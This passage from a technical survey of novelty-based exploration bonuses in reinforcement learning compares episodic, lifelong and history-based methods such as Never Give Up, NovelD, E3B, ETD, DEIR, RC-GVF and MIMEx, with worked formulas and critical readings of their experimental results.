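*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) went back to plain distance between embeddings and focused on choosing the features. Its embedding f uses inverse-dynamics features, which the paper calls the controllable state. These should ignore, for example, the pedestrians and vehicles that make every moment in a busy city look different even if the agent stands still.

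The agent stores the embedding of every observation in the episode. The episodic part of its bonus approximates the count rule 1/√N by replacing the count with a sum of similarities to the k nearest stored embeddings:

b = 1 ÷ (√(Σ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + c)

K(f(x), fᵢ) = ε ÷ (d² ÷ dₘ² + ε)

Here d is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, dₘ² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th neighbour, and ε and c are both 0.001. Dividing by dₘ² adjusts for how spread out the embeddings are in each task.

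K is 1 for an identical embedding, but it falls to 0.09 at a tenth of the typical distance dₘ and to 0.001 at the typical distance. The sum is therefore close to a count of near-exact matches. With k = 10, a view with one exact match and nine neighbours at the typical distance gets a bonus of 0.99, and a view with four exact matches gets 0.50, about what the count rule would give. A view with all ten neighbours at the typical distance gets 9.9.

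The agent multiplies the episodic bonus by a lifelong factor based on RND's prediction error, a = 1 + (error − mean) ÷ standard deviation, restricted to the range from 1 to 5. A view whose error is two standard deviations above average has its bonus tripled. A familiar view gets a factor of 1, so the lifelong factor can raise the episodic bonus but never lower it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues want this because a place the agent knows well may still lead to one it doesn't. However, the bonus never fades, so the agent never optimizes for the task alone. They address this by training a family of policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus. The policy with a weight of zero pursues only the extrinsic reward.

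The episodic memory also creates hidden state. The bonus for the same view in the same place depends on what the memory contains, so a task that was fully observable becomes a POMDP once the bonus is added. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore give the policy its previous bonus as an input and use a recurrent network to summarise the episode.

In 2020, their agent reached a median score of 1,344% of human level across 57 Atari games and averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-made features. The bonus has done much worse in procedurally generated worlds. In 2023, Henaff and colleagues combined its episodic part with a lifelong bonus and tested it on MiniHack, a set of small dungeons built on the game *NetHack*. The combination did better than no bonus but far worse than E3B. They suspect the problem is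 the Euclidean distance, in which one feature with a large scale can outweigh more informative ones.

### A rise in novelty, paid once per episode

An agent rewarded for novelty can keep collecting reward without leaving explored territory. *NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two paths, where m is some level of RND novelty. The first path passes one place with novelty m and five with novelty m/2, all in explored territory. The second passes one place with novelty m and four very familiar places with novelty m/10, then leaves explored territory and reaches a place with novelty 2m. The total RND bonus is 3.5m for the first path and 3.4m for the second, so an agent prefers the first.

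NovelD pays for the increase in novelty from one step to the next:

b = max(n(oₜ₊₁) − α × n(oₜ), 0) × I[Nₑ(oₜ₊₁) = 1]

In this formula, n is the RND novelty, Nₑ counts visits within the current episode, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, the path that stays in earns nothing and the path that breaks out earns 1.9m. In their tests, α = 0.5 worked best. With that value, a step between two equally unfamiliar places still earns half the novelty of either place.

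The factor I limits the bonus to the first visit to each state in an episode. Without it, an agent could step back and forth across the edge of the known area and be rewarded for the increase in novelty on every crossing. NovelD depends heavily on this restriction. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* reported in 2022 that NovelD and two other methods, RIDE and AGAC, all failed to learn a MiniGrid task once their episodic counts were removed. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the restriction to plain RND helped it, though not enough to match NovelD. They write the formula for states and substitute the observation where the state is unavailable. When the state is hidden, the choice of what to count makes a large difference.

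Zhang and colleagues let agents choose among four corridors of lengths 40, 10, 30 and 10, with no extrinsic reward. The RND agent made about 96,000 visits to the two short corridors and about 200 to each of the long ones. The NovelD agent made between 23,000 and 31,000 visits to each of the four. In 2021, NovelD solved every MiniGrid task with a static world within 120 million steps, while the four methods it was compared with scored zero on half of the tasks tested.

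### The elliptical bonus

A first-visit rule needs the agent to recognise an exact repeat, which rarely happens with camera images. E3B replaces the count with a quantity that works for any embedding φ. At each step of the episode the bonus is

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, with C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the embeddings of all earlier steps in the episode, I is here the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes it possible to invert C before the agent has seen anything.

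In a simple example, λ = 0.1 and there are only two possible views, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Embeddings like these, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are called one-hot. C starts with 0.1 in both diagonal entries, so its inverse has 10 in both, and the first visit to A earns a bonus of 10. That visit adds 1 to the first entry of C, making it 1.1, so the second visit earns 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91. The third earns 1 ÷ 2.1 = 0.48. The bonus for B is still 10, because visits to A don't change its entry. In general, with one-hot embeddings, a view with N earlier visits earns a bonus of 1/(N + λ).

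The drop in the bonus from 10 to 0.91 makes E3B behave much like a first-visit rule, and the size of the drop depends on λ. If λ were 1, the bonus would be 1 on the first visit and 0.5 on the second. E3B's designers tried λ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on MiniHack and kept 0.1.

With learned embeddings, a view can be partly new. After one visit to A, a view with embedding (0.6, 0.8) gets a bonus of 0.36 ÷ 1.1 + 0.64 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.7. Most of this comes from the second feature, which the agent hasn't yet encountered. After one visit each to A and B, the same view would get only 0.91, even if the agent had never seen it, because both of its features are familiar. The bonus depends on which directions in the embedding space the episode has covered. It is called elliptical because C describes an ellipse around the earlier embeddings, and the further outside the ellipse a new embedding falls,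 the larger its bonus. E3B uses 256 to 1,024 dimensions in practice, so there are many directions to cover.

Inverting a matrix of that size at every step would be slow, so E3B updates the inverse directly by subtracting uuᵀ ÷ (1 + b), where u = C⁻¹φ. This made the computation about three times as fast. For the first visit to A, u is (10, 0) and b is 10, so the first entry of the inverse goes from 10 to 10 − 100/11 = 0.91, as above.

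*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* tested E3B in 2022 on 16 MiniHack tasks, nine about finding a way through a dungeon and seven about using objects such as wands and potions. A MiniHack observation contains a picture of the map, a list of statistics and a text message. Versions of NovelD that counted the agent's positions did very well on the navigation tasks and failed on all the object tasks. Versions that counted messages did the reverse. E3B received the whole observation, used the same settings on every task, did well on both kinds and had the best overall result. Replacing the inverse-dynamics features with those of a random network or of the policy made it significantly worse, and so did computing the ellipse over all of training.

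On VizDoom, E3B solved both sparse-reward mazes, as did ICM and RIDE. In Habitat, a simulator with photorealistic interiors of real buildings, agents trained without extrinsic reward explored buildings they had never seen. The E3B agent revealed significantly more of these buildings than agents with ICM, RND or NovelD.

These results are weaker evidence about hidden state than they might seem, because MiniHack's statistics include the agent's coordinates and Habitat gives the agent its GPS position and compass heading. Two places that look the same therefore produce different observations. Inverse-dynamics training also encourages the network to use the coordinates, since a change in them reveals which way the agent moved.

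### This episode or all of training

The methods above differ in whether they compare a view with the current episode alone or with earlier training as well. Henaff and colleagues isolated this difference in 2023 with a MiniHack task in which the agent must cross six rooms with lava walls, and one step into the lava ends the episode. One agent received a lifelong bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it had visited its current position during training, and the other received an episodic bonus of 1 for its first visit to each position in an episode. The researchers varied the number of different maps. A score of 1 is perfect, and agents without a bonus scored close to 0.

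| Different maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus | Similarity between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.278 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.198 |

Ten maps were enough to make the lifelong bonus useless, and the last column helps to explain why. For each map, Henaff and colleagues computed the value of each position from its distance to the goal, then measured how well these values agree between two random maps. A lifelong bonus sends the agent to one region after another as the bonus in each runs out. If the valuable positions are the same in every map, the agent will eventually find them and can stay with them, but if they move, the goal will often lie in a region whose bonus has already run out.

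How well each bonus works therefore depends on how much the value of a feature varies between episodes, and the number of maps is only one cause of that variation. When Henaff and colleagues counted text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 and the episodic one 0.59 on the same kind of rooms with an unlimited supply of maps. A message such as "The door opens!" means progress in any dungeon, and the similarity between maps rose to 0.951. On a task with a key and a locked room, the lifelong bonus scored 0.97 and the episodic one 0.89.

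In a fixed MiniHack world with many dead ends, similar to the earlier example of identical corridors, the episodic bonus averaged 0.10 and the lifelong bonus averaged 0.96. Results with the episodic bonus varied widely between runs.

Multiplying the two bonuses, so that a first visit in the episode earns a bonus of 1/√N, gave 0.83 on the lava rooms with unlimited maps, 0.91 on the corridors, and 0.99 and 0.97 on the tasks with message counts. Multiplying also helped with bonuses that need no hand-picked features. Over the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by the lifelong bonus of RND or NovelD greatly improved the median score, whereas adding them did not improve it. Henaff and colleagues attribute this to the lifelong bonus shrinking throughout training, so that in a sum it soon becomes negligible next to the episodic term, while in a product it still determines which of two views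 gets the larger bonus.

Multiplying the RND and E3B bonuses doesn't always give the best result. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the world never changes, RND did well, E3B did poorly, and their product came close to RND. In Habitat, where each episode takes place in a different building, E3B did well, RND did poorly, and the product was in between. Choosing a bonus also depends on knowing how the world varies, which a designer may be able to judge for a game but less easily for features that a network has learned.

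### Distance in time

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, argue that the weak point of all these bonuses is how they measure closeness. They compared three measures in a 17 × 17 spiral maze, where two cells on either side of a wall are neighbours on the map but many steps apart. They trained each measure on 100 episodes of 50 steps, then plotted the distance from one cell to every other.

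The Euclidean distance between inverse-dynamics embeddings did not grow smoothly along the spiral. The reachability classifier from Episodic Curiosity identified the nearby cells correctly but hardly distinguished among the rest, as one would expect of a network trained to classify whether two views are within k steps. The paper's own measure, the temporal distance, rose steadily with the length of the walk. A more complicated maze gave the same ranking. The comparison is a set of coloured maps without error figures, and it is a fairer test of Never Give Up than of E3B, because E3B's ellipse rescales each direction and so does not give a Euclidean distance.

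To define the temporal distance, Jiang and colleagues start from the probability that the policy, having started at x, is at y at some later time, with distant times counting for less:

p(y | x) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Pr(sₖ = y | s₀ = x)

The distance from x to y compares this with the probability of being at y after starting there:

d(x, y) = log( p(y | y) ÷ p(y | x) )

This distance equals −log E[γᴴ], where H is the number of steps the policy takes to first reach y from x. With γ = 0.99, the distance is 10 × log(1/0.99), or about 0.10, if H is always 10, and about 1.0 if H is always 100. When H varies, fast arrivals affect the distance more than slow ones. If the policy needs 10 steps half of the time and 1,000 steps the other half, the distance is the same as if it always needed about 79 steps, although the average is 505.

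This kind of distance, called a quasimetric, is never negative, is zero only from a state to itself, and is never longer than a detour through another state. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction, as it should when an agent can drop off a ledge but has to walk around to get back up.

The agent learns d by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. From its recent episodes, it draws a batch of pairs in which xᵢ is a state and yᵢ is a state from later in the same episode. The gap between them is random and averages about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Each pair gets the score f(x, y) = c(y) − d(x, y), where c is a second network that absorbs how common y is regardless of the starting point. The loss to minimise is

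L = −Σᵢ [ log( exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) + log( exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ, yᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true yᵢ among all the y's in the batch, and the second is the same probability for xᵢ among the x's. In a batch of two pairs, a network that scores every pair equally assigns 0.5 to each true match, and each logarithm contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the true pairs score 2 points higher than the mismatched ones, the probability is 0.88 and the contribution falls to 0.13. The network can reach this lower loss only by making d small for states that follow one another and large for states that don't. After training, the agent discards c and keeps d.

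The bonus is the smallest distance from any earlier state of the episode to the current one:

b(sₜ) = min d(sₖ, sₜ) over all k < t

The bonus is zero when the agent returns to a state. The previous state is always in the memory and one step away, which would make every bonus tiny if d only counted steps. Savinov and colleagues solved this problem with their threshold. Here, d avoids it by depending on how the policy usually behaves. Suppose the policy goes straight from the previous state to the current one with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 500 steps to get there. Then the distance is about 2.25, more than 200 times the 0.01 of a step the policy always takes. The agent can therefore still get a large bonus for steps it rarely makes, such as opening a door it has only just learned to open.

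In ablations on MiniGrid, taking the minimum distance worked better than taking the 10% quantile, which corresponds to the 90th percentile of similarity in Episodic Curiosity, or averaging over the nearest neighbours. Making the distance symmetric made almost no difference. When Jiang and colleagues kept the bonus but replaced the temporal distance with a Euclidean distance on inverse-dynamics features, results were about the same on the largest Door Key task. The temporal distance was clearly better on a version of Obstructed Maze in which the key is inside a box and a ball blocks the door.

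Jiang and colleagues then compared the full method, ETD, with seven others on eight of the hardest MiniGrid tasks, using recurrent policies throughout. They report that ETD learned fastest on all eight. On the full Obstructed Maze, it came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, about half as many as the runner-up, NovelD, needed. E3B, Episodic Curiosity and DEIR, a bonus that also draws on an embedding of the history, did reasonably well. Never Give Up's bonus did badly again, and RND hardly worked at all, which fits Henaff and colleagues' finding about lifelong bonuses and changing maps.

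ETD also matched or beat NovelD, DEIR and an agent without a bonus in two environments with image observations, Crafter (a 2-D survival game with 22 achievements to unlock) and a set of first-person 3-D mazes in MiniWorld. ETD improved on having no bonus in three simulated control tasks with fairly sparse rewards. It didn't help in several others, because the agent found the reward without a bonus.

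Jiang and colleagues name some limits of ETD. It has no lifelong part, which restricts its use in worlds that stay the same. Its distance between two states can be infinite if the agent can't get from one to the other, as when a door locks behind it. Like any episodic bonus, it also makes the reward depend on the past, which introduces hidden state.

### What the features drop, and what they can't tell apart

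The best argument for measuring novelty on the current observation is that good features remove most of the problems. Inverse-dynamics features discard much of the variation that causes spurious novelty, and learning them requires no model of the environment, only data the agent already collects. The remaining distinctions, such as where the agent is standing and whether a door is open, are fairly few, and covering them is close to what a designer means by exploring. The policy can handle memory, which it needs for the task anyway. ETD's results on MiniGrid, where the agent sees at most 49 tiles, show that this combination can work well.

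But the features are less selective than the argument suggests. MiniHack's object tasks offer 78 actions by default, most of them useless for the task. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper, or to fight when there is no enemy, changes nothing in the dungeon but produces its own distinct message. Because the message reveals which action was taken, inverse-dynamics training favours features that keep it. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* reports that agents trained with E3B learned to run through these actions to see the messages. Neither E3B nor any of the methods it was compared with solved the object tasks until the researchers removed the useless actions by hand. E3B's good results on those seven tasks come from the reduced set. The features can also discard something the agent needs, like the colour of the sign in the earlier example, because no action affects it.

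Better training could reduce both errors, but it can't help with aliasing, because two rooms with identical views have identical embeddings under any of these methods. Suppose the agent has seen one such room once in the episode and now enters the other for the first time. E3B gives a bonus of 0.91, compared with 10 for an unfamiliar view. Never Give Up gives about 1 instead of nearly 10. NovelD with observation counts gives no bonus. ETD also gives none, because the quasimetric distance from any input to itself is zero.

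Aliasing also distorts what the networks learn about the rest of the world. If two junctions look the same but are 3 and 43 steps from a red door, the distance network receives the same input for both and can learn only one answer. When the training data contain both equally often, that answer corresponds to about 21 steps, which is wrong at either junction.

How much this matters depends on the environment. Savinov and colleagues' mazes had random wall textures, and a photorealistic building seldom contains two views that match exactly, so researchers can reasonably treat aliasing as rare there. It is common in grid worlds with plain corridors and wherever the sensor is coarse. Giving the policy more memory doesn't change the bonus in these environments. An agent with a recurrent policy may have enough information to tell the second room from the first, but E3B will still give it a bonus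 of 0.91 for entering the second.

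## Novelty measured on the history

Researchers who measure novelty on the history try to give the bonus the same information that a policy with memory has. They train a network to compress the sequence of observations and actions into a vector, called the history embedding, and use that vector in computing the bonus. The main difficulty is getting the embedding to keep the relevant information.

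### The circular dependence

If a network gave two histories the same vector exactly when the agent should act the same way after both, counting visits to these vectors would work in a POMDP as counting states does in an MDP. But the network has to learn this summary from histories that cover the world broadly, and the bonus is supposed to produce those histories. Without the summary, every history looks unique and the counts are uninformative. Guo calls this a circular dependency in *Trajectory Covering Features for Systematic Exploration in POMDP*, a student preprint on Brown University's website.

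In the example where a sign's colour marks the right door, suppose the agent has never reached the doors. Nothing in its experience depends on the colour, so training doesn't make the summary encode the colour, and histories that began with a red sign get nearly the same vector as those that began with a green one. Once the agent has tried both doors in red-sign episodes, the doors also look familiar in green-sign episodes, so a lifelong bonus no longer sends the agent to them, though those visits would have taught it that the colour matters.

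The vectors also drift as the network learns. Guo points out that a familiar history can get a new vector and earn a bonus again, while a new history can get a vector like those that old histories used to have. Counts from early in training then no longer match the current vectors.

In *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020) compared four kinds of exploration reward in two simulators built from scans of real buildings. Their curiosity reward was the error of a network that predicted the next state of the policy's own recurrent network. They chose that state over image features because it helped with partial observability. Curiosity still came last of the four in both simulators, and in the larger buildings it also fell behind an agent that only imitated an expert. They attribute this to curiosity's need for a state representation that accounts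 for what the agent cannot see. The comparison favours the novelty reward, which was a privileged count of visited grid cells, but the results suggest that reusing the policy's recurrent state does not make up for the missing information.

### DEIR

Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *DEIR*, train a separate recurrent network for the bonus, on a task that needs no extrinsic reward. Their bonus still requires a new view, and the history decides how large the bonus for that view should be. Their concern is novelty that the agent didn't cause. Let D be the distance between the next observation oₜ₊₁ and an observation oᵢ from earlier in the episode, and let sₜ and sᵢ be the hidden states at those two steps. The quantity to maximise is

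J = D × I(D; aₜ | sₜ, sᵢ)

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action aₜ reduces the uncertainty about D when both states are already known. If a screen shows static whatever the agent does, knowing the action doesn't help to predict D. I is then 0, and so is J, however different the frames look.

The agent can't compute I, so Wan and colleagues replace it with something simpler. Mutual information is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the two distributions are P, the distribution of D given the states and the action, and Q, the distribution of D given the states alone. A known inequality bounds the KL divergence from below by the total variation distance V, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

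KL(P‖Q) ≥ −log(1 − V²)

The next step assumes a deterministic environment. The state and action then fix the next observation, so P puts all its probability on one value of D, and V = 1 − Q(D). Substituting this gives

KL(P‖Q) ≥ −log(2Q(D) − Q(D)²) ≥ −log 2 − log Q(D)

The bound is largest when the action produced a distance that was improbable before the agent acted. To give Q a definite form, Wan and colleagues assume that D follows an exponential distribution whose mean is d, the distance between the hidden states sₜ and sᵢ. Their reasoning is that a limited view makes observations similar with minor variations, and they report that the distances in their experiments fit this. Under the assumption,

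−log Q(D) = log d + D/d

They multiply by D, drop the constant and the logarithm, and take the smallest value over all earlier steps, which leaves D²/d. Since the agent doesn't know the hidden states, the history embedding stands in for them:

b = minᵢ [ dist²(oₜ₊₁, oᵢ) ÷ (dist(hₜ, hᵢ) + ε) ]

The o's are embeddings of single observations, the h's are embeddings of the history up to each step, dist is Euclidean distance, and ε = 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero.

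Suppose the current step is compared with two earlier steps in the episode. For the first, the views are 0.4 apart and the histories 0.2 apart, which gives 0.4² ÷ 0.2 = 0.8. For the second, the views are 0.3 apart and the histories 1.0 apart, which gives 0.3² ÷ 1.0 = 0.09. The agent receives the smaller value, 0.09.

The derivation is better read as motivation than as proof. When d is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so dropping the logarithm raises the value, and the result is no longer a lower bound on J. With D = 0.3 and d = 0.5, log d + D/d is −0.09, while the part Wan and colleagues keep is 0.6. They report that the simpler formula works as well as the fuller one or better. The assumption of a deterministic environment also fits poorly with the aim of ignoring randomness, although the bonus still performed well when they added noise to the observations. The formula rewards static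 if the embeddings respond to it, so any protection against static has to come from how the embeddings are trained.

The distance between histories is in the denominator, so a large difference between two histories makes the bonus smaller. This is because the bonus is meant to reward what the action caused. If the agent's situation was nearly the same as before and the view is very different, the action probably made the difference, but if the situation was already very different, a different view is expected.

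This rule doesn't help with aliasing, because DEIR uses the history only to rescale the novelty of views. When the new view exactly matches one from earlier in the episode, the numerator for that step is 0, so the minimum is 0 and the agent gets no bonus, whatever route it took. If a second room's view differs from the first's by only 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.02 when the histories are 0.5 apart and at most 0.005 when they are 2 apart. The bonus therefore shrinks as the history gives clearer evidence that the agent is somewhere else.

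### What the recurrent discriminator learns

DEIR gets its two kinds of embedding from a network that learns to tell true next observations from false ones. The network receives the current observation, the action, and a candidate for the next observation. A convolutional network embeds both observations. A recurrent network combines these embeddings with its state from earlier in the episode and outputs the history embeddings. The final part of the network estimates the probability that the candidate is real. In training, half of the candidates are real.

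The false examples come from a queue of recent observations whose bonus was at least average. The algorithm draws two candidates from the queue and keeps one that differs from the true example. The training data therefore depend on the bonus, so the circular dependence is still present, though weaker than in Guo's account.

The task gives the network a reason to use memory. Suppose the agent turns back towards a door, and the candidates are a view with the door open and a view with it closed. The current observation doesn't show the door, so the network can tell which view is real only from earlier in the episode. Static doesn't help with the task, because random pixels don't make one candidate a likelier successor than another. Training therefore doesn't tend to encode static in the embeddings, which probably explains more of DEIR's tolerance for noise than the derivation does.

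Wan and colleagues tested what the history embeddings contain. They collected data in an 8 × 8 version of Door Key, using an agent without a novelty bonus, and trained three networks on it. One was the discriminator, one predicted the next observation, and one inferred the action from two consecutive observations. They then trained predictors on each network's history embeddings to recover five facts taken from the simulator: whether the agent had picked up the key, whether it had opened the door, and its distances to the key, the door and the goal. The discriminator's embeddings gave the most accurate predictions.

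They suggest that the action-inferring network gains little from the past, since two real observations usually reveal the action, and that the observation-predicting network depends too much on visual detail. The shared data set makes this a fair comparison of the three training tasks, but weaker evidence about exploration. The agent that collected the data went on to reach a near-optimal policy without help, so the embeddings came from experience that included the key, the door and the goal. In a task that needs a bonus, the network has to form its embeddings before the agent has found them.

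In 2023, DEIR reached the best known result on the full Obstructed Maze, the hardest standard MiniGrid task anyone had solved, with about 70% of the frames NovelD needed. It also matched or beat other bonuses on four video games with procedurally generated levels. In 2025, ETD learned faster than DEIR. *MIR* (2025) extends DEIR to teams. An agent earns a further reward when a teammate's observation is new compared with that teammate's earlier ones, and the embeddings come from DEIR's convolutional and recurrent networks.

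### Predicting the future from the history

Ramesh and colleagues use the history as an input to the novelty measure itself. Their method, RC-GVF (random curiosity with general value functions), starts like RND with a fixed random network Z, which turns each observation into 128 meaningless numbers. They treat these numbers as pseudo-rewards. An ordinary value function predicts the discounted sum of future rewards under the current policy, and a general value function does the same for any other signal. For each pseudo-reward, the predictors learn to estimate

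G = Z(oₜ) + γz Z(oₜ₊₁) + γz² Z(oₜ₊₂) + …

where γz is a discount factor separate from the one for the task. If γz is 0, only the first term remains, and the target is RND's.

Ramesh and colleagues used γz = 0.6 by default, so the sum reaches about 11 steps ahead. If each pseudo-reward is at most 1, the terms from the nth later step onwards add at most 0.6ⁿ ÷ 0.4, which is 0.015 for n = 10 and 0.009 for n = 11. The first horizon that leaves out less than 0.01 is therefore 11. With γz = 0.95, the same calculation gives about 148 steps.

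A sum over future steps depends on chance and on the agent's choices, so some prediction error remains however much the predictors learn. A bonus based on the error alone would keep rewarding the agent for this randomness, which is known as the noisy TV problem. To avoid this, Ramesh and colleagues train two predictors and multiply their average squared error by the variance between their predictions, then add up the products for all 128 pseudo-rewards.

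For one pseudo-reward, suppose the sum is 2.0 and the predictors gave 1.4 and 1.8. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The variance between the predictions is 0.08, so the contribution to the bonus is 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.016. If both predictors had given 1.6, the squared error would still be 0.16, but the variance would be 0 and so would the contribution.

In this design, a history can help the predictors tell identical-looking rooms apart. Suppose one such room leads to a sum of 1 and another to a sum of 3, and the agent visits both equally often. Predictors that receive only the current view settle on 2 in both rooms, which is always wrong, but the bonus is 0 because they agree. Without a history, the method treats aliasing as if it were noise. Predictors with a memory can learn 1 for one room and 3 for the other. Until they do, they are likely to disagree, so the bonus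 continues. Ramesh and colleagues used recurrent predictors in their MiniGrid experiments, giving them the observations, actions and pseudo-rewards so far. Unlike DEIR's bonus, their bonus can reward a view that the agent has already seen in the same episode.

The bonus is lifelong because what the predictors have learned carries over between episodes, although the recurrent state resets. The predictions concern the current policy, so a change of policy can make a familiar state unpredictable again. Ramesh and colleagues consider this an advantage because it encourages varied behaviour, but they warn that it can cause too much exploration.

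The most striking result came from their 2022 experiment with a "diabolical lock". The lock has 100 columns and three rows, and the agent moves one column forward at every step. It starts in one of the two upper rows. One of its ten actions takes it to a random upper row of the next column, and the other nine drop it into the bottom row, where it stays until the episode ends. The right action differs from state to state but stays the same across episodes. Each right action gives a reward of −0.01, except the last, which gives 10. An agent choosing at random would open the lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The table gives the farthest column the agents reached, averaged over ten runs, with the range in brackets.

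| Frames | RC-GVF | RND |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 94 (83–100) | 37 (27–47) |
| 20 million | 100 (100–100) | 46 (33–58) |

Ramesh and colleagues explain that the future becomes very predictable once the agent falls into the bottom row, so the bonus there disappears, while the upper rows keep producing new observations. RND scores only the present observation, so its bonus does not reflect this difference.

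The experiment shows the value of predicting several steps ahead, but it is not evidence for using the history. The predictors were plain networks with no recurrence, and the observations nearly revealed the state. Each observation is the row and column encoded as zeros and ones, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added and then a fixed rotation applied. Noise that small would almost never make one state look like another. The agent can also see that it has failed, unlike in the combination lock that theorists use to prove that exploration is hard.

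### Filling gaps in the recent past

*Sequential Generative Exploration Model for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had earlier based a bonus on a model of whole sequences. The model summarizes past observations and actions and predicts several steps ahead, and the agent receives a bonus for the prediction error. Predicting further ahead is meant to make the bonus more informative than a one-step error. In 3-D navigation tasks in VizDoom and DeepMind Lab, the agent learned significantly faster than agents using other exploration methods. This bonus is lifelong, since the model trains on all the agent's experience.

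*MIMEx* (Lin and Jabri, 2023) predicts the past instead. At each step it embeds the last T observations, hides a random 70% of the embeddings, and has a transformer (a network that relates every element of a sequence to the others) reconstruct the hidden ones. The reconstruction error is the bonus. An ordinary view in an unusual sequence can therefore produce a bonus, as with the second blue tile in a row in Ramesh and colleagues' corridor.

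Lin and Jabri present this as a generalisation of older methods. RND hides the features of the current observation and predicts them with no other context, while ICM hides the next observation's features and predicts them from the current ones and the action. Predicting more hidden elements in a longer sequence is harder, so it should take longer to learn and the bonus should last longer.

Because of the window, the bonus can't reflect anything the agent saw more than T steps ago, so a sign at the entrance stops affecting it long before the agent reaches the doors. The random hiding also adds noise to the bonus, because a surprising view counts towards the error only when it is hidden, which happens 70% of the time. The bonus is lifelong, for the same reason as Yin and colleagues'.

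In 2023, Lin and Jabri tested MIMEx on eight robot-arm tasks with camera input, after removing the parts of the reward that guide the arm towards its target. On one task, an agent with random action noise succeeded more than 80% of the time with the full reward and failed completely once they removed one such part. With the MIMEx bonus, it had some success. MIMEx beat ICM, RND and random noise on all eight tasks, with the largest margins on the hardest. On six simulated control tasks, it did better than the others on two and about the same on four. Lin and Jabri didn't compare MIMEx with an episodic bonus, and they didn't set out to test memory.

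A bonus that rewards surprise still draws the agent to noise, however well it uses the history. In their alarm example, Viteri and colleagues give the agent the best possible forecast, the exact Bayesian probability of each next observation given its entire history. The expected surprise then equals the forecast's entropy, which doesn't fall even when the agent understands the randomness perfectly, so the best policy still chooses the random display. RC-GVF's variance factor addresses this problem by making the bonus zero once its predictors agree. Yin and colleagues' bonus and MIMEx use the error itself, without such a factor.

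### Recurrences that never train

Guo avoids the circular dependence by not learning the summary. A recurrent network with fixed random weights still gives different histories different vectors, and those vectors never drift. RND already does this for single observations, and Guo extends the idea to sequences. The fixed network is the target, and a second recurrent network is trained as the predictor. The bonus is lifelong.

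The simplest frozen recurrence is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard kind of recurrent network, with its random initial weights. Its weakness is that each update shrinks the influence of earlier inputs, so the start of a long episode fades from the vector. Guo's two alternatives keep it. Both use the update

hₜ = R hₜ₋₁ + W eₜ

where eₜ is a fixed random embedding of the current observation and the previous action, W is a fixed random matrix, and R is a matrix that changes a vector's direction without changing its length. In the first alternative, R is a product of random reflections. In the second, R splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed, so that some pairs complete a turn in a few steps and others take about as long as an episode.

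A single pair that turns by 90° per step shows how rotation records order. Let a blue tile add (1, 0) and a white tile add (0, 1). After blue and then white, the pair is (0, 2), because the rotation takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) before the white tile adds another (0, 1). After white and then blue, it is (0, 0), because the rotation takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0) and the blue tile cancels it. The tile counts are the same in both cases. Guo sets the shortest period to one step, so the fastest pair makes a full turn each step, which is the same as not rotating. That pair only sums its inputs and doesn't record their order.

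Guo designed a small task in which a bonus on single observations should not help. The agent moves around a ring of five numbers for 20 steps, observing the current number. Each step takes it up or down by one, except that with probability 20% the next number is random. At the end it earns 1 if the sum of all the numbers it saw is divisible by 4, and 10 if the sum is divisible by 7. The agent cannot work out this sum from any single observation.

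The task is a cleaner test of memory than of finding rare rewards. A random agent's total is about equally likely to leave any remainder, so roughly one episode in seven gives a reward of 10 and one in four gives a reward of 1, for an average near 1.7. The hard part for the agent is working out what the rewards depend on.

Guo also tried the frozen recurrences with Coin Flip Networks, another way of estimating counts. At each visit the algorithm draws a random vector of +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the average vector for each input. The average of N coin flips shrinks towards 0 as 1/√N, so the length of the prediction can serve as the count rule's bonus.

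| Task | With RND | With Coin Flip Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Modular lock | Frozen GRU best | Frozen GRU best, then reflections and rotations, then single observation |
| RockSample (finding good rocks with a sensor that is noisier at a distance) | Frozen GRU and reflections ahead of rotations and single observation | All three recurrences ahead of single observation |
| PointMaze (steering through a maze from a limited view) | All three recurrences ahead of single observation | Not tested |
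| MiniGrid Key Corridor | Reflections best | Not tested |

These results support bonuses on histories over bonuses on single observations, but less firmly than the preprint's abstract suggests. The abstract says that all the recurrent methods beat the non-recurrent ones across four environments and two frameworks, but the second framework covered only two of the environments. With RND, the text says that each recurrent variant won on at least three of the four tasks. The preprint also contradicts itself about which recurrence is best. One caption says that reflections and rotations consistently outperform the frozen GRU, with some of the largest gaps on the lock, while the text ranks the GRU first there. Each curve averages only four or five runs.

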